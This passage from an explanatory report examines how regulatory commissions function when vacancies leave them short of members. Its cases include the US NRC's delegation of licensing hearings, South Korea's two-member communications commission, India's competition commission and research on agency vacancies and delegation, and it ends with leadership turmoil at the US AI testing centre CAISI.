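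The commissioners reasoned that the law had never required them to check the staff's work, and that a further formal check was "simply unnecessary" now that the agency had decades of experience. The public also could not speak at the old hearing. But people at the new meeting cannot comment on the safety evaluation, because staff have not written it yet. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, objected in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) that the meeting produces no findings and does not require a commissioner.

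Staff must still bring significant issues to the commissioners, who can give directions at any point. But the commissioners no longer have a hearing at the end of each review that requires them to look at it, so much depends on whether staff recognise a problem as significant and are willing to raise it.

The change also makes licensing less vulnerable to vacancies, although the commissioners did not give this as a reason. If the commission loses its quorum, staff can hold mandatory hearings and finish their reviews under authority they received from a full commission. The delegation does not cover appeals from licensing boards or new policy questions that only the commission can settle, so these would still have to wait for three members.

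The delegation does not cover contested hearings, but the NRC has proposed speeding them up too. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal would shorten schedules and make it harder to raise an issue late. Two bills in Congress would abolish the mandatory hearing.

### The case for leaving licences to experts

Supporters of delegation argue that a second review by commissioners takes time without improving the decision. The best evidence is the Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which found that the hearings delayed licences by four to seven months and never led to findings different from the staff's. The hearings also added 5 to 15 per cent to staff hours. The delay figures probably overstate the time saved by the latest change, because the written hearing for Kemmerer was completed within three months.

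A check can also be useful without ever reversing a result, because engineers who expect commissioners to question them may write a more careful evaluation. A count of reversals would not measure that effect. The record shows only that the hearings rarely, if ever, caught a mistake the staff had missed.

The agency issued later permits faster. In September 2026 it approved the Tennessee Valley Authority's small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The authority had held an early site permit there since 2019, so the comparison with Kemmerer overstates the improvement. Long Mott received its permit on 9 November, just over 19 months after its developer applied, according to Patel's *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*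 (2026).

The executive order does not fully explain the faster pace, because staff had already been reviewing Kemmerer for a year when Trump signed it. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, told Camacho that the administration had to learn that the NRC was already getting faster.

Nieh, who became chair in January 2026, denies that speed has reduced quality. "We are not rushing our work," he told reporters, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). He argued that much of the technical basis for the new rules had been in development for more than a decade.

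### The case that pressure weakens judgment

Delegation works only if the agency keeps its experts and lets them disagree. Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior executives and specialists, and had hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published that September, found a net loss of about 500 staff over two years. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements. The ADVANCE Act had given the agency new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 the NRC had used only the power to award bonuses, giving $335,000 to 18 people.

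The losses included two top staff officials. The NRC fired its executive director for operations and promoted Michael King, a longtime employee, to the post. The commissioners later delegated the hearing to that position. The general counsel resigned, and her successor came from the Energy Department. Camacho reported that both new officials sit on a steering committee with an Energy Department lawyer. The committee brings together the regulator and the promoters of nuclear power, which Congress had separated in the 1970s.

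Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. Two Energy Department officials said that the department's representative had never told commissioners how to vote on a specific item. Both accounts could be true, since an administration can influence an agency through appointments and rules without intervening in individual votes.

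The White House's control over rules is much clearer. Since February 2025 one of its offices has reviewed the NRC's significant rules before publication, and the president settles any disagreement. The review can also slow the agency down. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

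The deadlines could distort a review even if nobody gives an improper instruction. Suppose staff discover a difficult safety question in the seventeenth month, through no fault of the applicant. The order does not extend the deadline in that case. Staff can reject the application, finish late and lose fees, or approve it with conditions and hope to resolve the question before the reactor operates. The last choice will often be reasonable, because the reactor still needs an operating licence, but by that stage the developer may have spent billions of dollars on construction.

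Reviews by other departments raise a similar problem. The order tells the NRC not to reconsider risks that the Energy or Defense Department has already addressed in testing a design. Wright told senators in 2025 about a meeting in which an Energy Department lawyer expected the NRC to "rubber-stamp" such designs, and said he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed simultaneous reviews. Guidance issued in January 2026 lets NRC staff observe the other departments' work and ask questions. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, called the guidance a "good thing" but thought it would matter more how the agency treats designs those departments have approved.

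None of this is evidence that staff approved an unsafe reactor or changed a finding under pressure. It is also too early to tell whether the reviews behind the faster permits were sound, because none of the reactors has operated and a design error might take years to appear.

The staff's written objections would be better evidence. NRC employees who disagree with a document can file a formal "non-concurrence". In a letter of 18 September published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the agency for these objections and its reasons for each major change in a programme covering 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents.

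## South Korea's communications regulator: a five-seat commission run by two

The Korea Communications Commission (KCC) licensed broadcasters, helped choose the directors of public ones, and enforced rules for telecoms companies and app stores. It had five seats, but from late August 2023 it never had more than two members, both chosen by the president. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs at least three members to vote, but the KCC's founding law set no minimum. The two members kept voting, and courts have since disagreed about whether those votes were valid.

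### How five members became two

The president chose two of the KCC's five members, including the chair. The National Assembly recommended the other three, one from the president's party and two from the opposition, for the president to appoint. A full commission therefore gave the president's side a three-to-two majority, but filling every seat required the Assembly to put names forward and the president to accept them.

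That cooperation broke down in 2023. In March the Assembly, where the opposition Democratic Party had a majority, recommended Choi Min-hee, a former lawmaker, for a seat. President Yoon Suk Yeol did not appoint her, and she withdrew in November. In May Yoon dismissed the KCC's chair, Han Sang-hyuk, whom prosecutors had charged over alleged score-rigging in a television channel's licence review. A court acquitted Han and five others in November 2026, according to Edaily's *All six acquitted, including Han Sang-hyuk* (2026). Other members' terms ended in August 2023, and nobody replaced them.

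The opposition then turned to impeachment. Lee Dong-kwan resigned as chair in December 2023 and Kim Hong-il in July 2024, each as the Assembly prepared to impeach him, according to Seo's (2026) opinion column *A three-year gap heavier than the 63.7 billion won fine*. Each resignation left the commission with one member. Lee Jin-sook became chair on 31 July 2024. That day she and the only other member, Kim Tae-kyu, voted on new directors for two public broadcasters, KBS and MBC. Two days later the Assembly impeached her by 186 votes to 1, according to The Asia Business Daily's *After Two Days of Work, 'Impeachment' of I Jin-sook*. Impeachment suspends a Korean official until the Constitutional Court rules, so the commission again had only one working member, Kim Tae-kyu.

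### Whether two can be a majority

Article 13(2) of the KCC's law required the approval of a majority of the members in office but did not say how many had to attend. A decision therefore needed three votes when all five seats were filled, and both votes when only two were. The dispute was over whether the law allowed the commission to make decisions with only two members in office.

| Date | Court | Two-member decision in dispute | Result |
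|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seoul Administrative Court | Six new directors of the foundation that controls MBC | Suspended until after trial |
| 17 October 2024 | Seoul Administrative Court | Fine on an MBC programme | Cancelled |
| 23 January 2025 | Constitutional Court | Votes on KBS and MBC directors, as grounds for removing the chair | Impeachment dismissed, 4–4 |
| 28 November 2025 | Seoul Administrative Court | Approval of a new largest shareholder for the news channel YTN | Cancelled |
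| 22 January 2026 | Seoul Administrative Court | Recommendation of seven KBS directors | Appointments cancelled |
| 15 May 2026 | Seoul Administrative Court | Appointment of KBS's auditor | Upheld |

The August 2024 court order covered six of the nine seats on the board that oversees MBC, according to the editorial *Politicians must clear the public broadcast mess*. The judges thought decisions made by only two members could defeat the law's aim of protecting free and fair broadcasting through a diverse commission.

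In the October case, the KCC had fined MBC's *PD Notebook* 15 million won for citing a disputed interview. The court held that "logically at least three members are required" for majority rule to work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Cancels Fine Against MBC PD Notebook*. The court also said the two-member vote had shut out anyone with different interests.

In the YTN case, the court reasoned that when a commission has only two members, one dissent blocks any decision, so a majority can never outvote a minority. The judges preferred a full commission of five with three votes in favour, but would accept three members present, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Orders Korea Communications Commission to Revoke Approval*. They had to infer this minimum from the commission's purpose, whereas the US Supreme Court could rely on a three-member quorum in the statute when it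 ruled against the two-member labour board.

### A constitutional court short of judges

The Constitutional Court nearly lost its own quorum before it could decide the case of Lee, the chair accused of making decisions with too few colleagues. The law requires at least seven of the court's nine justices to hear a case, and three justices' terms were due to end on 17 October 2024. Lee argued that her trial would then stop and leave her suspended without a hearing. The justices accepted her argument and on 14 October unanimously suspended the seven-member requirement where expired terms had caused the vacancies, according to the legal newspaper Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo (2024).

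In January 2025, four of eight justices voted to remove Lee, two short of the six required. *Deploring the dismissal of the impeachment of KCC chair Lee Jin-sook* (2025), a statement by Minbyun, a lawyers' group that wanted Lee removed, sets out the arguments on both sides.

The four justices who voted to dismiss the case read "members in office" as those holding office at the time of the vote. They reasoned that two members can still exchange views and can decide only if they agree. They also noted that the laws for two other broadcasting bodies specify how many members must attend. They thought the legislature had left such a rule out of the KCC's law so that the commission could keep working if political disputes held up appointments.

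The other four relied on the law's purpose and on the constitutional protection of broadcasting. They reasoned that the legislature had chosen a commission of five rather than a single head. If two members were accepted as enough once, they would have to be accepted regardless of why the other seats were vacant.

Minbyun added that two members have a "majority" only when they agree. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a voting rule can require unanimity. The concern about who was missing is stronger, because the president had chosen both members and had declined to appoint the Assembly's nominee, so the literal reading let him benefit from an empty seat. The same reading also seems to let one member act alone, since one is a majority of one. Only the dismissing justices' remarks about discussion suggest that two is the minimum.

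The tie ended the impeachment without a majority for either reading, but when Lee returned to work after 174 days, she told reporters that the dismissal reflected the will of the whole court, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jin-sook at work*. The administrative court continued to strike down two-member decisions until one of its divisions upheld the auditor's appointment in May 2026. A higher court had earlier suspended that appointment, and the Supreme Court had let the suspension stand, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules KCC's Two-Member Appointment of KBS Auditor "Lawful"*.

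The change of government in June 2025 also affected who defended the old votes. President Lee Jae-myung inherited the KBS directors' case as the defendant, accepted the January 2026 ruling and waived his appeal. Some of the directors appealed themselves, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Orders KBS Board Members Appointed by Former President Yoon to Halt Duties*.

### Three years to fine Google and Apple

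In 2021 South Korea became the first country to ban app stores from forcing developers to use the stores' own payment systems. The rules took effect in March 2022, and the KCC began investigating that August, according to The Investor. On 6 October 2023 it proposed fining Google up to 47.5 billion won and Apple up to 20.5 billion, about $50 million in total, KED Global reported in *Apple, Google may face $50.4 mn fine over in-app billing in Korea*. The KCC found that both companies allowed other payment systems inside apps but charged a 26 per cent commission on them, which left developers little reason to switch.

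The proposal had no legal effect until the commissioners heard the companies and voted. In an earlier case against three mobile networks, the KCC had moved from notice to a fine of about 50 billion won in 47 days, according to Seo. The same process took more than three years for Google and Apple. Ahn and Jung (2026) reported in *Google and Apple fined 63.7 billion won over forced in-app payments* that the regulator blamed the delay on problems with the commission's membership and operation. The companies' objections also slowed the case, according to Ahn's *Sanctions on Google and Apple imminent* (2026).

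Vacancies cannot be the whole explanation, because the KCC had two members for much of the nine months after the proposal. They approved the YTN deal in February 2024 and could have voted on the fines under the same rule. They may have hesitated because Google and Apple could have challenged a fine approved by only two members. After the *PD Notebook* ruling that October, the companies could have cited a recent case in which a court cancelled a fine on that ground.

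The delay favoured the companies because the commission could not order them to change their terms until it voted. In the meantime, nobody was enforcing the law meant to protect developers.

The KCC's successor finally voted on 28 October 2026, fining Google 42.9 billion won and Apple 20.81 billion won, a combined $47.6 million, according to *Korea fines Google, Apple combined $47.6 mil. over in-app payment practices* (Nam, 2026). Apple's share rose a little from the 2023 figures, but the total fell slightly. The 2023 figures were the legal maximum at the time, whereas the final fines were calculated from the companies' relevant Korean sales, which lowered the total.

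The commission also ordered both companies to allow links to outside payment pages and revise their fees. They have one month from receiving the order to submit a plan and three months to carry it out, so the final deadline is late January 2027 at the earliest. Google had already announced lower fees and outside payments from 31 December, but the commission gave it no credit for changes that had not yet taken effect in Korea. Google expressed regret at the decision, and Apple said it disagreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google and Apple fined in South Korea over in-app payment rules*). The commission said it would defend the fines if either company sued.

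### Seven seats and a quorum of four

In October 2025 a new law abolished the KCC and created the Korea Media and Communications Commission. Lee Jin-sook, who lost her post, challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court agreed to a full review, as Financial News (2025) reported.

The new body has seven seats, three full-time and four part-time. The president nominates two members, the ruling party recommends two and the opposition three, according to DigitalToday (2026). Under operating rules that DigitalToday described in May 2026, at least four members must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present decides. Because the quorum is fixed at four, a majority of all seven seats, two members can no longer run the commission.

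The stricter rule did not speed up appointments. The commission could do almost nothing for six months, until four more members joined the president's two nominees on 1 April 2026, leaving one opposition seat empty.

The six members held their first meeting on 10 April and dealt with 23 delayed items, according to DigitalToday. The items included renewals for 150 broadcasting stations whose licences had already expired. The commission renewed 133 and sent the other 17, whose review scores were too low, to a hearing. It also penalised 373 businesses for breaking rules on location data.

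The president's two nominees and the ruling party's two are enough to open a meeting without the opposition. *Media commission to count recused members towards its meeting quorum* (Park, 2026) reports that the commission decided in September 2026 to count a recused member towards the four needed to meet but not towards the vote. If four attend and one is recused, two of the remaining three could decide for the seven-seat body. A few members can also decide for the US Federal Trade Commission, because its quorum falls when members are recused.

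In July 2026 the new members also reversed one of their predecessors' disputed decisions. They revoked Kim Sung-geun's appointment to the board overseeing MBC, which two KCC members had made in August 2023, according to Money Today's *Broadcast Media and Communications Commission Cancels Appointment of Kim Sung-geun* (2026).

At a meeting on 14 August, the members disagreed about whether to revoke the 2024 approval of YTN's new owner. The two recommended by the ruling party wanted to revoke it without waiting for the appeals to finish. The two recommended by the opposition wanted to wait for a final judgment or the results of investigations. They argued that the new owner had not chosen how the KCC voted, and warned that revoking the approval too early could expose the government to damages. One presidential nominee agreed that the procedure was flawed but wanted more facts. The other, the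 chair, had recused himself because he had once submitted an opinion on the case. The meeting ended without a vote, as Seo (2026) reported in *"Can be revoked" vs "Wait for the Supreme Court"*.

### India and the doctrine of necessity

The Korean courts disagreed about whether two members were enough, but India's statute clearly set a quorum of three for the Competition Commission of India, which reviews large mergers. The commission was left with two members when its chair retired in October 2022. Companies could not complete a merger that needed its approval until it decided or 210 days had passed, so even a harmless deal faced months of delay. In early 2023 the two members began approving mergers anyway, under the doctrine of necessity.

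The common-law doctrine of necessity lets a disqualified decision-maker act if nobody else can lawfully decide. It developed mainly for conflicts of interest. For example, every judge has a stake in a dispute over judges' pay, so without the doctrine no court could hear the case.

The necessity must be real, and it justifies an exception only as far as the situation requires. India's Supreme Court applied this limit in *Election Commission of India v. Subramaniam Swamy* (1996), a case about alleged bias by the head of a three-member commission. The court told him to leave the matter to his two colleagues and take part only if they disagreed.

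The doctrine applies less readily to a missing quorum than to a conflict of interest. A conflicted judge still holds the office, whereas a commission below its quorum lacks members whom the legislature required. The government could also have ended the necessity at any time by appointing someone. If courts accepted the argument freely, a government could leave seats empty and let the remaining members carry on, which is what a fixed quorum is meant to prevent. Trying the argument on merger approvals was relatively safe because the companies wanted the approvals and often nobody opposed them.

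An association of Indian start-ups had complained about Google's app-store billing terms, but the two-member commission had not heard the complaint. In *Alliance of Digital India Foundation v. Competition Commission of India* (2023), the Delhi High Court told the commission to hear it. The judge relied on a clause in the competition statute under which a vacancy does not invalidate the commission's proceedings. A new chair took office in May 2023 and restored the quorum.

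## What studies across many agencies found

The commissions described so far attracted attention because something went wrong, often leading to a lawsuit. They are therefore a poor guide to how much harm an ordinary vacancy does. Researchers have looked for general patterns by comparing many US federal agencies, but most of those agencies have a single head.

### Why an empty post might matter

On average, a quarter of the key posts that need Senate confirmation were vacant between 1977 and 2005, according to the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell, whom Piper and Lewis (2022) cite in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* O'Connell and others argued that agencies waiting for a confirmed leader postpone decisions and prepare less well for crises such as hurricanes. Until recently, most of the evidence was anecdotal.

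A backlog of federal retirement claims at the Office of Personnel Management illustrates the argument. The office's staff process the claims by hand in an abandoned limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Kathleen McGettigan, a career official, ran the office temporarily from January to June 2021. Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, point out that she could not have automated the process in that time, because that required the cooperation of hundreds of agencies. Staff and members of Congress also had little reason to commit to a plan that her successor might drop.

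Temporary leaders such as McGettigan often know the agency better than the appointees they stand in for. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government concludes that temporary leaders generally hurt performance and accountability but sometimes bring needed expertise.

Vacancies are also different from turnover, though earlier research often treated them as the same problem. Under the first Trump administration, four people served as secretary of veterans affairs, but the post lacked a confirmed holder for only about four months. During the same administration, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had one temporary leader for years and never had a confirmed one.

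### What federal executives reported in 2020

Both vacancy studies use a 2020 survey of senior federal officials, which the researchers ran with the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation. Of the 16,232 people they contacted, 1,485 completed the survey. They also counted how many months each agency's top post had lacked a confirmed holder between President Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and the start of the survey in June 2020. They treated a post as vacant even if an acting official was doing the job.

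Piper and Lewis asked executives to rate their own agency's performance from 1 to 5. Richardson and colleagues used ratings from executives in other agencies, most of whom worked with the agency they were rating. They adjusted these ratings for how generously each person scored and put them on a new scale, which ran from −1.96 to 1.41. The standard deviation in the table measures how much the ratings varied between agencies.

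| | Piper and Lewis | Richardson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who rated the agency | Its own executives | Executives of other agencies |
| Agencies compared | 61 to 76 | 101 to 125 |
| Average vacancy | 17 months | 18 months |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Lower rating for each 12 months vacant | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Lower rating if vacant for all 42 months | 0.25 to 0.46 | About 0.50 |

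Agencies with longer vacancies had lower ratings in both studies. Piper and Lewis summarise their result as a drop of about one standard deviation after three or four years without a confirmed leader, but their estimates range from about half a standard deviation to about one.

Richardson and colleagues also found that most of the decline in ratings comes early in a vacancy. Based on their published coefficients, the first year lowers an agency's rating by roughly 0.29, the second by another 0.18 and the third by only 0.06. An agency may adapt once its staff stop expecting a new leader. Piper and Lewis did not find this pattern in their smaller sample, so it is less certain than the overall decline.

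The survey gives some support to the proposed explanation. In agencies with longer vacancies, executives were less satisfied with their agency and less likely to agree that it was investing in its future. Their answers about whether the agency had a sense of urgency showed no clear link with vacancies.

### Could something else explain the lower ratings?

The main weakness of both studies is that they compare different agencies at one moment, so the agencies with long vacancies may have been weaker to begin with. The researchers tried to account for this with 2014 survey ratings of each agency's workforce. Piper and Lewis also checked whether agencies with less skilled workforces went on to have longer vacancies, and found no clear evidence that they did.

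Piper and Lewis's result is still fragile. The link between vacancies and self-ratings was statistically significant only when they added controls. They calculated that it would lose significance if an unmeasured factor explained more than about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance. The factor would have to explain about 26 per cent to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

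The president's intentions are one such influence. *Strategic subdelegation*, by Feinstein and Nou, cites research by Christina Kinane (2021) and others indicating that presidents choose which posts to fill, which to give to acting officials and which to leave empty, depending on the effect on policy. A president who wants an agency to do less might leave its top post vacant and also cut its budget. The agency's poor performance would then be attributed to the vacancy, even though the budget cut partly caused it.

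Richardson and colleagues tried to account for presidential attention by identifying the departments responsible for policies in Trump's 2016 campaign programme. This measure is imprecise, because a candidate can mention a policy in order to abolish it. These departments had lower ratings than others.

Party bias is a less serious problem. Republican executives rated agencies somewhat higher than Democratic executives did, as might be expected under a Republican president, but the two groups broadly agreed on which agencies performed well. When Richardson and colleagues excluded the agencies on which the parties clearly disagreed, the estimated effect of vacancies grew slightly.

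### Why surveys and output counts can disagree

Researchers use surveys because they have no common measure for comparing agencies. They can compare companies by profit, but they can't easily compare the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement cases with the Federal Aviation Administration's work on flight safety. Some scholars have instead studied tasks that many agencies share, such as forecasting budgets, avoiding payment errors or answering requests for documents. These are easier to measure, but an agency can do them well and still fail at its main job.

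A survey covers an agency's main job but records opinions about it. Executives who know that an agency has no confirmed leader may assume that it is struggling. Those rating their own agency may also want to look good. Piper and Lewis argue that this desire would hide some of the harm, because when the top post is vacant, career executives are more likely to be in charge and so to feel responsible for the results.

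They compared these self-ratings with two other measures. The first was a set of scores based on employees' views of how their units performed during the pandemic. Among agencies headed by a Senate-confirmed appointee, these scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the self-ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The second came from the same 2020 survey, in which executives also rated the workforces of agencies other than their own. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the self-ratings. Each measure may capture something real, but the correlations are low enough that the three are clearly not measuring the same thing.

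Opinions of an agency and counts of its output could differ especially widely when a commission lacks a quorum. The Merit Systems Protection Board issued no rulings of its own from 2017 to 2022, but its administrative judges continued hearing appeals, and people who dealt with them might still have rated the agency well. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, a count of penalties in early 2026 would have suggested that a one-member body was working well, regardless of what outsiders thought of its decisions.

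### Why the results transfer poorly to commissions

Independent commissions made up about 18 per cent of the agencies in Piper and Lewis's study and 8 per cent of those in Richardson and colleagues' study. Each study included only about ten commissions, too few to estimate separately how vacancies affect them.

The researchers also counted a commission as vacant only when it had no chair, so their studies provide almost no evidence about quorums or deadlocks. Their measure would not capture the FCC's loss of its quorum in June 2025, because Brendan Carr remained chair, or an empty fifth seat that left a commission evenly split.

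The studies mainly compare permanent leaders with acting ones, whereas a vacancy on a commission usually removes a vote.

A vacancy on a commission could do less or more harm than the studies suggest. A five-member commission that loses one member still has four confirmed leaders who can plan ahead and deal with Congress. But if it later drops from three members to two, it may lose the legal power to decide anything. A study that assumes each additional month or empty seat does similar damage would miss this sudden change.

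Richardson and colleagues found that commissions were rated about 0.2 lower than otherwise similar agencies, after allowing for vacancies in the chair. Piper and Lewis found no clear difference. Both samples included so few commissions that neither result is a good reason to prefer or reject the commission form.

### Measuring political views from donations

Researchers who study delegated authority need to know whether the people giving away power agree politically with the people receiving it. Feinstein and Nou estimate this from campaign donations, using a database that places donors on a liberal-to-conservative scale according to which candidates they support. The average score is zero, negative scores are more liberal, and most people fall within about one point of the average.

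Feinstein and Nou measure the political distance between an agency's head and its career staff. They compare the head's score with the average score of donors who named the agency as their employer, leaving out political appointees. The distance is the difference between the two figures. If the staff average is −0.25, a conservative head who scores 1.0 is 1.25 away from the staff, and a liberal head who scores −1.0 is 0.75 away.

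Few civil servants donate, and those who do may not have typical views, so the average may not represent the agency's staff. It also covers the whole agency, while the power usually goes to one office. But this measure can track changes from one election to the next, whereas older ones often gave each agency a single fixed score.

Donations can also reveal differences that party labels hide. Norman Mineta, a Democrat, served in the cabinets of both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, so he probably disagreed with at least one of them. Donation records might also show that a commissioner satisfies a party-balance rule in name only.

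Feinstein and Nou assign each agency one head for each year, so their results cannot show whether a commission split three to two between parties delegates differently from one whose members all belong to the same party.

### Who receives delegated power

Feinstein and Nou searched the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, for delegations published between June 1979 and August 2019 and found 5,549. Many only allowed staff to give advice or perform clerical tasks, so they classified 1,400 by hand and trained a computer program to sort the rest. This left 1,596 in which political appointees gave civil servants power to make decisions, such as issuing fines, granting waivers or settling lawsuits.

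*Submerged Independent Agencies*, a companion paper by Feinstein and Nou, found that career staff received 59 per cent of delegations of decision-making power and other appointees received most of the rest. At least 44 per cent of the career recipients belonged to the Senior Executive Service. Appointees can move members of this service to other posts more easily than they can move ordinary civil servants. The law protects all the career recipients from dismissal for political reasons.

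Commissions feature more prominently here than in the vacancy studies. Six of the ten offices that delegated most to career staff were boards or commissions, including the SEC, the FCC and the Federal Reserve. These six made about 27 per cent of the delegations to career staff.

The count treats every delegation as equal, whether it covers a minor waiver or a major approval. One unusual event can also greatly affect the total. In April 1994 the head of the Rural Electrification Administration, a small agency that lent money to rural utilities, delegated 121 powers in a single notice, almost 8 per cent of the forty-year total. Agencies can also delegate in internal manuals or on their websites, and twenty departments and major agencies published no delegations in the Federal Register.

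### When appointees give power away

Appointees delegated more when their views were closer to those of the career staff. Feinstein and Nou compared an agency at the 25th percentile of political distance between the two groups with one at the 75th. Their model predicts 1.46 fewer delegations a year at the agency with the larger distance, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 3.3.

That drop is larger than the average agency's total of about one delegation a year. This is possible because most agencies delegate nothing in a typical year and a few delegate a great deal. Simpler models give a smaller effect, between 0.55 and 0.76 fewer delegations for each extra point of political distance. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because it was the same in all 18 versions of the analysis.

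Feinstein and Nou think appointees delegate partly to protect their policies from the next administration. A cabinet secretary who expects to lose power may want a like-minded career official to make future decisions. But the result also fits the simpler explanation that any manager who delegates to save time will choose people whose judgment they trust.

The timing of delegations helps to separate these explanations. If appointees want to protect their policies, they should delegate more just before the other party takes over. Feinstein and Nou found an increase in the last three months of a presidency, although it was statistically significant in only some versions of their analysis. They found no increase at the end of a first term when the president had won re-election. This supports their explanation, because those appointees did not expect hostile successors.

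The evidence for commissions is weaker still. *Submerged Independent Agencies* analyses executive agencies separately from agencies whose heads had removal protection, most of which were commissions. In the executive agencies, the estimated rate of delegation was three to five times higher in the final three months. There was no clear change in the protected agencies, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 70 per cent to a fivefold increase, so it is not evidence that commissioners behave differently.

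In the most striking delegations among the earlier cases, the members of FERC in 2017 and the privacy board in 2024 delegated powers so that staff could keep working if the body lost its quorum. Neither paper examines this motive. FERC's commissioners set their delegation to expire soon after the quorum returned, so they were not trying to bind their successors.

### Taking the power back

Appointees rarely withdraw a delegation. Feinstein and Nou found 48 withdrawals, about one for every 33 delegations to career staff, and 19 of the withdrawals came in President Clinton's second term. They found no clear effect of political distance on withdrawals, but with so few cases, they could easily have missed one.

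Some delegations probably survive because they work well, and others may survive because new leaders do not know about them. Luis Aguilar, a former SEC commissioner, warned newcomers that they would sometimes first hear from the press about decisions made in the commission's name. By his count, the commission had delegated powers to its staff in more than 376 rules.

A published delegation can also bind the agency that made it. Courts require agencies to follow their own rules, a principle known as the Accardi doctrine after a 1954 deportation case. An agency head who has delegated a decision to a subordinate may therefore have to amend the rule before overruling the subordinate.

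At a commission, amending a rule that delegates authority takes a majority. In 2011 the FCC's Democratic majority voted three to two to let its wireless bureau settle disputes over data roaming, the use of one mobile company's network by another's customers. Three years later the bureau sided with T-Mobile in a dispute over what the roaming rule meant. The two Republican commissioners disagreed and asked the chair for a vote, but he never held one. One complained that he "didn't just go through the confirmation process" to have bureaus make commissioners' decisions. The 2011 vote had in effect left the minority unable to bring such disputes before the full commission.

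### Accountability and competence

Feinstein and Nou worry that delegations like this make it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible, because career officials are not elected and the president cannot easily dismiss them. But the researchers also think delegation can speed up decisions and let people who understand the subject make them. They regard the overall effect as an open question.

Piper and Lewis cite several earlier studies in which government programmes run by career professionals performed better than comparable programmes run by political appointees. Lewis, who worked on some of this research, attributed part of the advantage to career managers' greater experience and longer service. His 2007 study used the government's own performance scores, and other researchers have found signs of political bias in such scores.

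These results fit the record at the NRC, where the Breakthrough Institute found that commissioners' hearings had never led to findings different from the staff's. But while career officials may run a programme such as a loan scheme better than appointees would, that does not give them a better claim to settle disputed policies, such as whether one company should own television stations reaching more than half the country's households.

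The programme studies also provide little evidence about who should make the final decision when an appointee and a career expert disagree. Commissioners can use their staff's expertise by asking for a recommendation before they vote. To show that full delegation is better, researchers would need to compare the two arrangements on similar decisions, and none of these studies does that.

### Outcomes nobody has measured well

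The vacancy researchers asked whether an agency was effective, and the delegation researchers counted transfers of power. Bednar and Phillips's data on 76 commissions cover the rules for acting. None of this work measures whether agencies made correct decisions or whether the public was safer as a result.

Accuracy is hard to measure because an agency's mistakes may stay hidden. A nuclear regulator may miss a design flaw that nobody notices for decades. If it wrongly rejects a safe design, the reactor will never operate and show that the decision was wrong. Court reversals are easier to count, but they cover only the decisions that somebody appeals, and judges often defer to the agency on technical questions.

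A more convincing study could compare similar applications decided shortly before and after a commissioner left because a term had ended on a date Congress fixed years earlier. The timing of such a departure has nothing to do with how well the agency is performing. Outside experts could review the files without knowing how many members had voted. Researchers would still need enough cases, and commissioners who know a colleague is about to leave may hurry some decisions through, as FERC's did with three pipelines in February 2017.

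## AI oversight bodies that exist or are proposed

Most of the agencies in these studies had a single head, and American oversight of AI is similar. No commission regulates frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Individual officials in the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the White House decide which models the government examines, and in June 2026 one official forced a company to withdraw two models. Because these officials act individually, they don't need a quorum. The weak points are who holds each post, who can dismiss that person and how much the public learns about the decisions.

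### The testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, and it cannot approve or block a model.

The Commerce Department chooses CAISI's director without a Senate vote, so it can quickly fill the post or change its choice. In April 2026 it picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned three months later (Axios, 2026, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*), and MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as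 acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

CAISI could legally keep working throughout these changes because an acting head has the same powers as a permanent one. But it became hard to tell who was in charge. Around the time Fall was appointed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes both facts to the news site The Information.

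The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross in June about reports that somebody had ordered it to stop. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argued that its public findings helped other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of what a model can do may help an attacker. But even with one member, the privacy board still publishes staff reports that outsiders can criticise.

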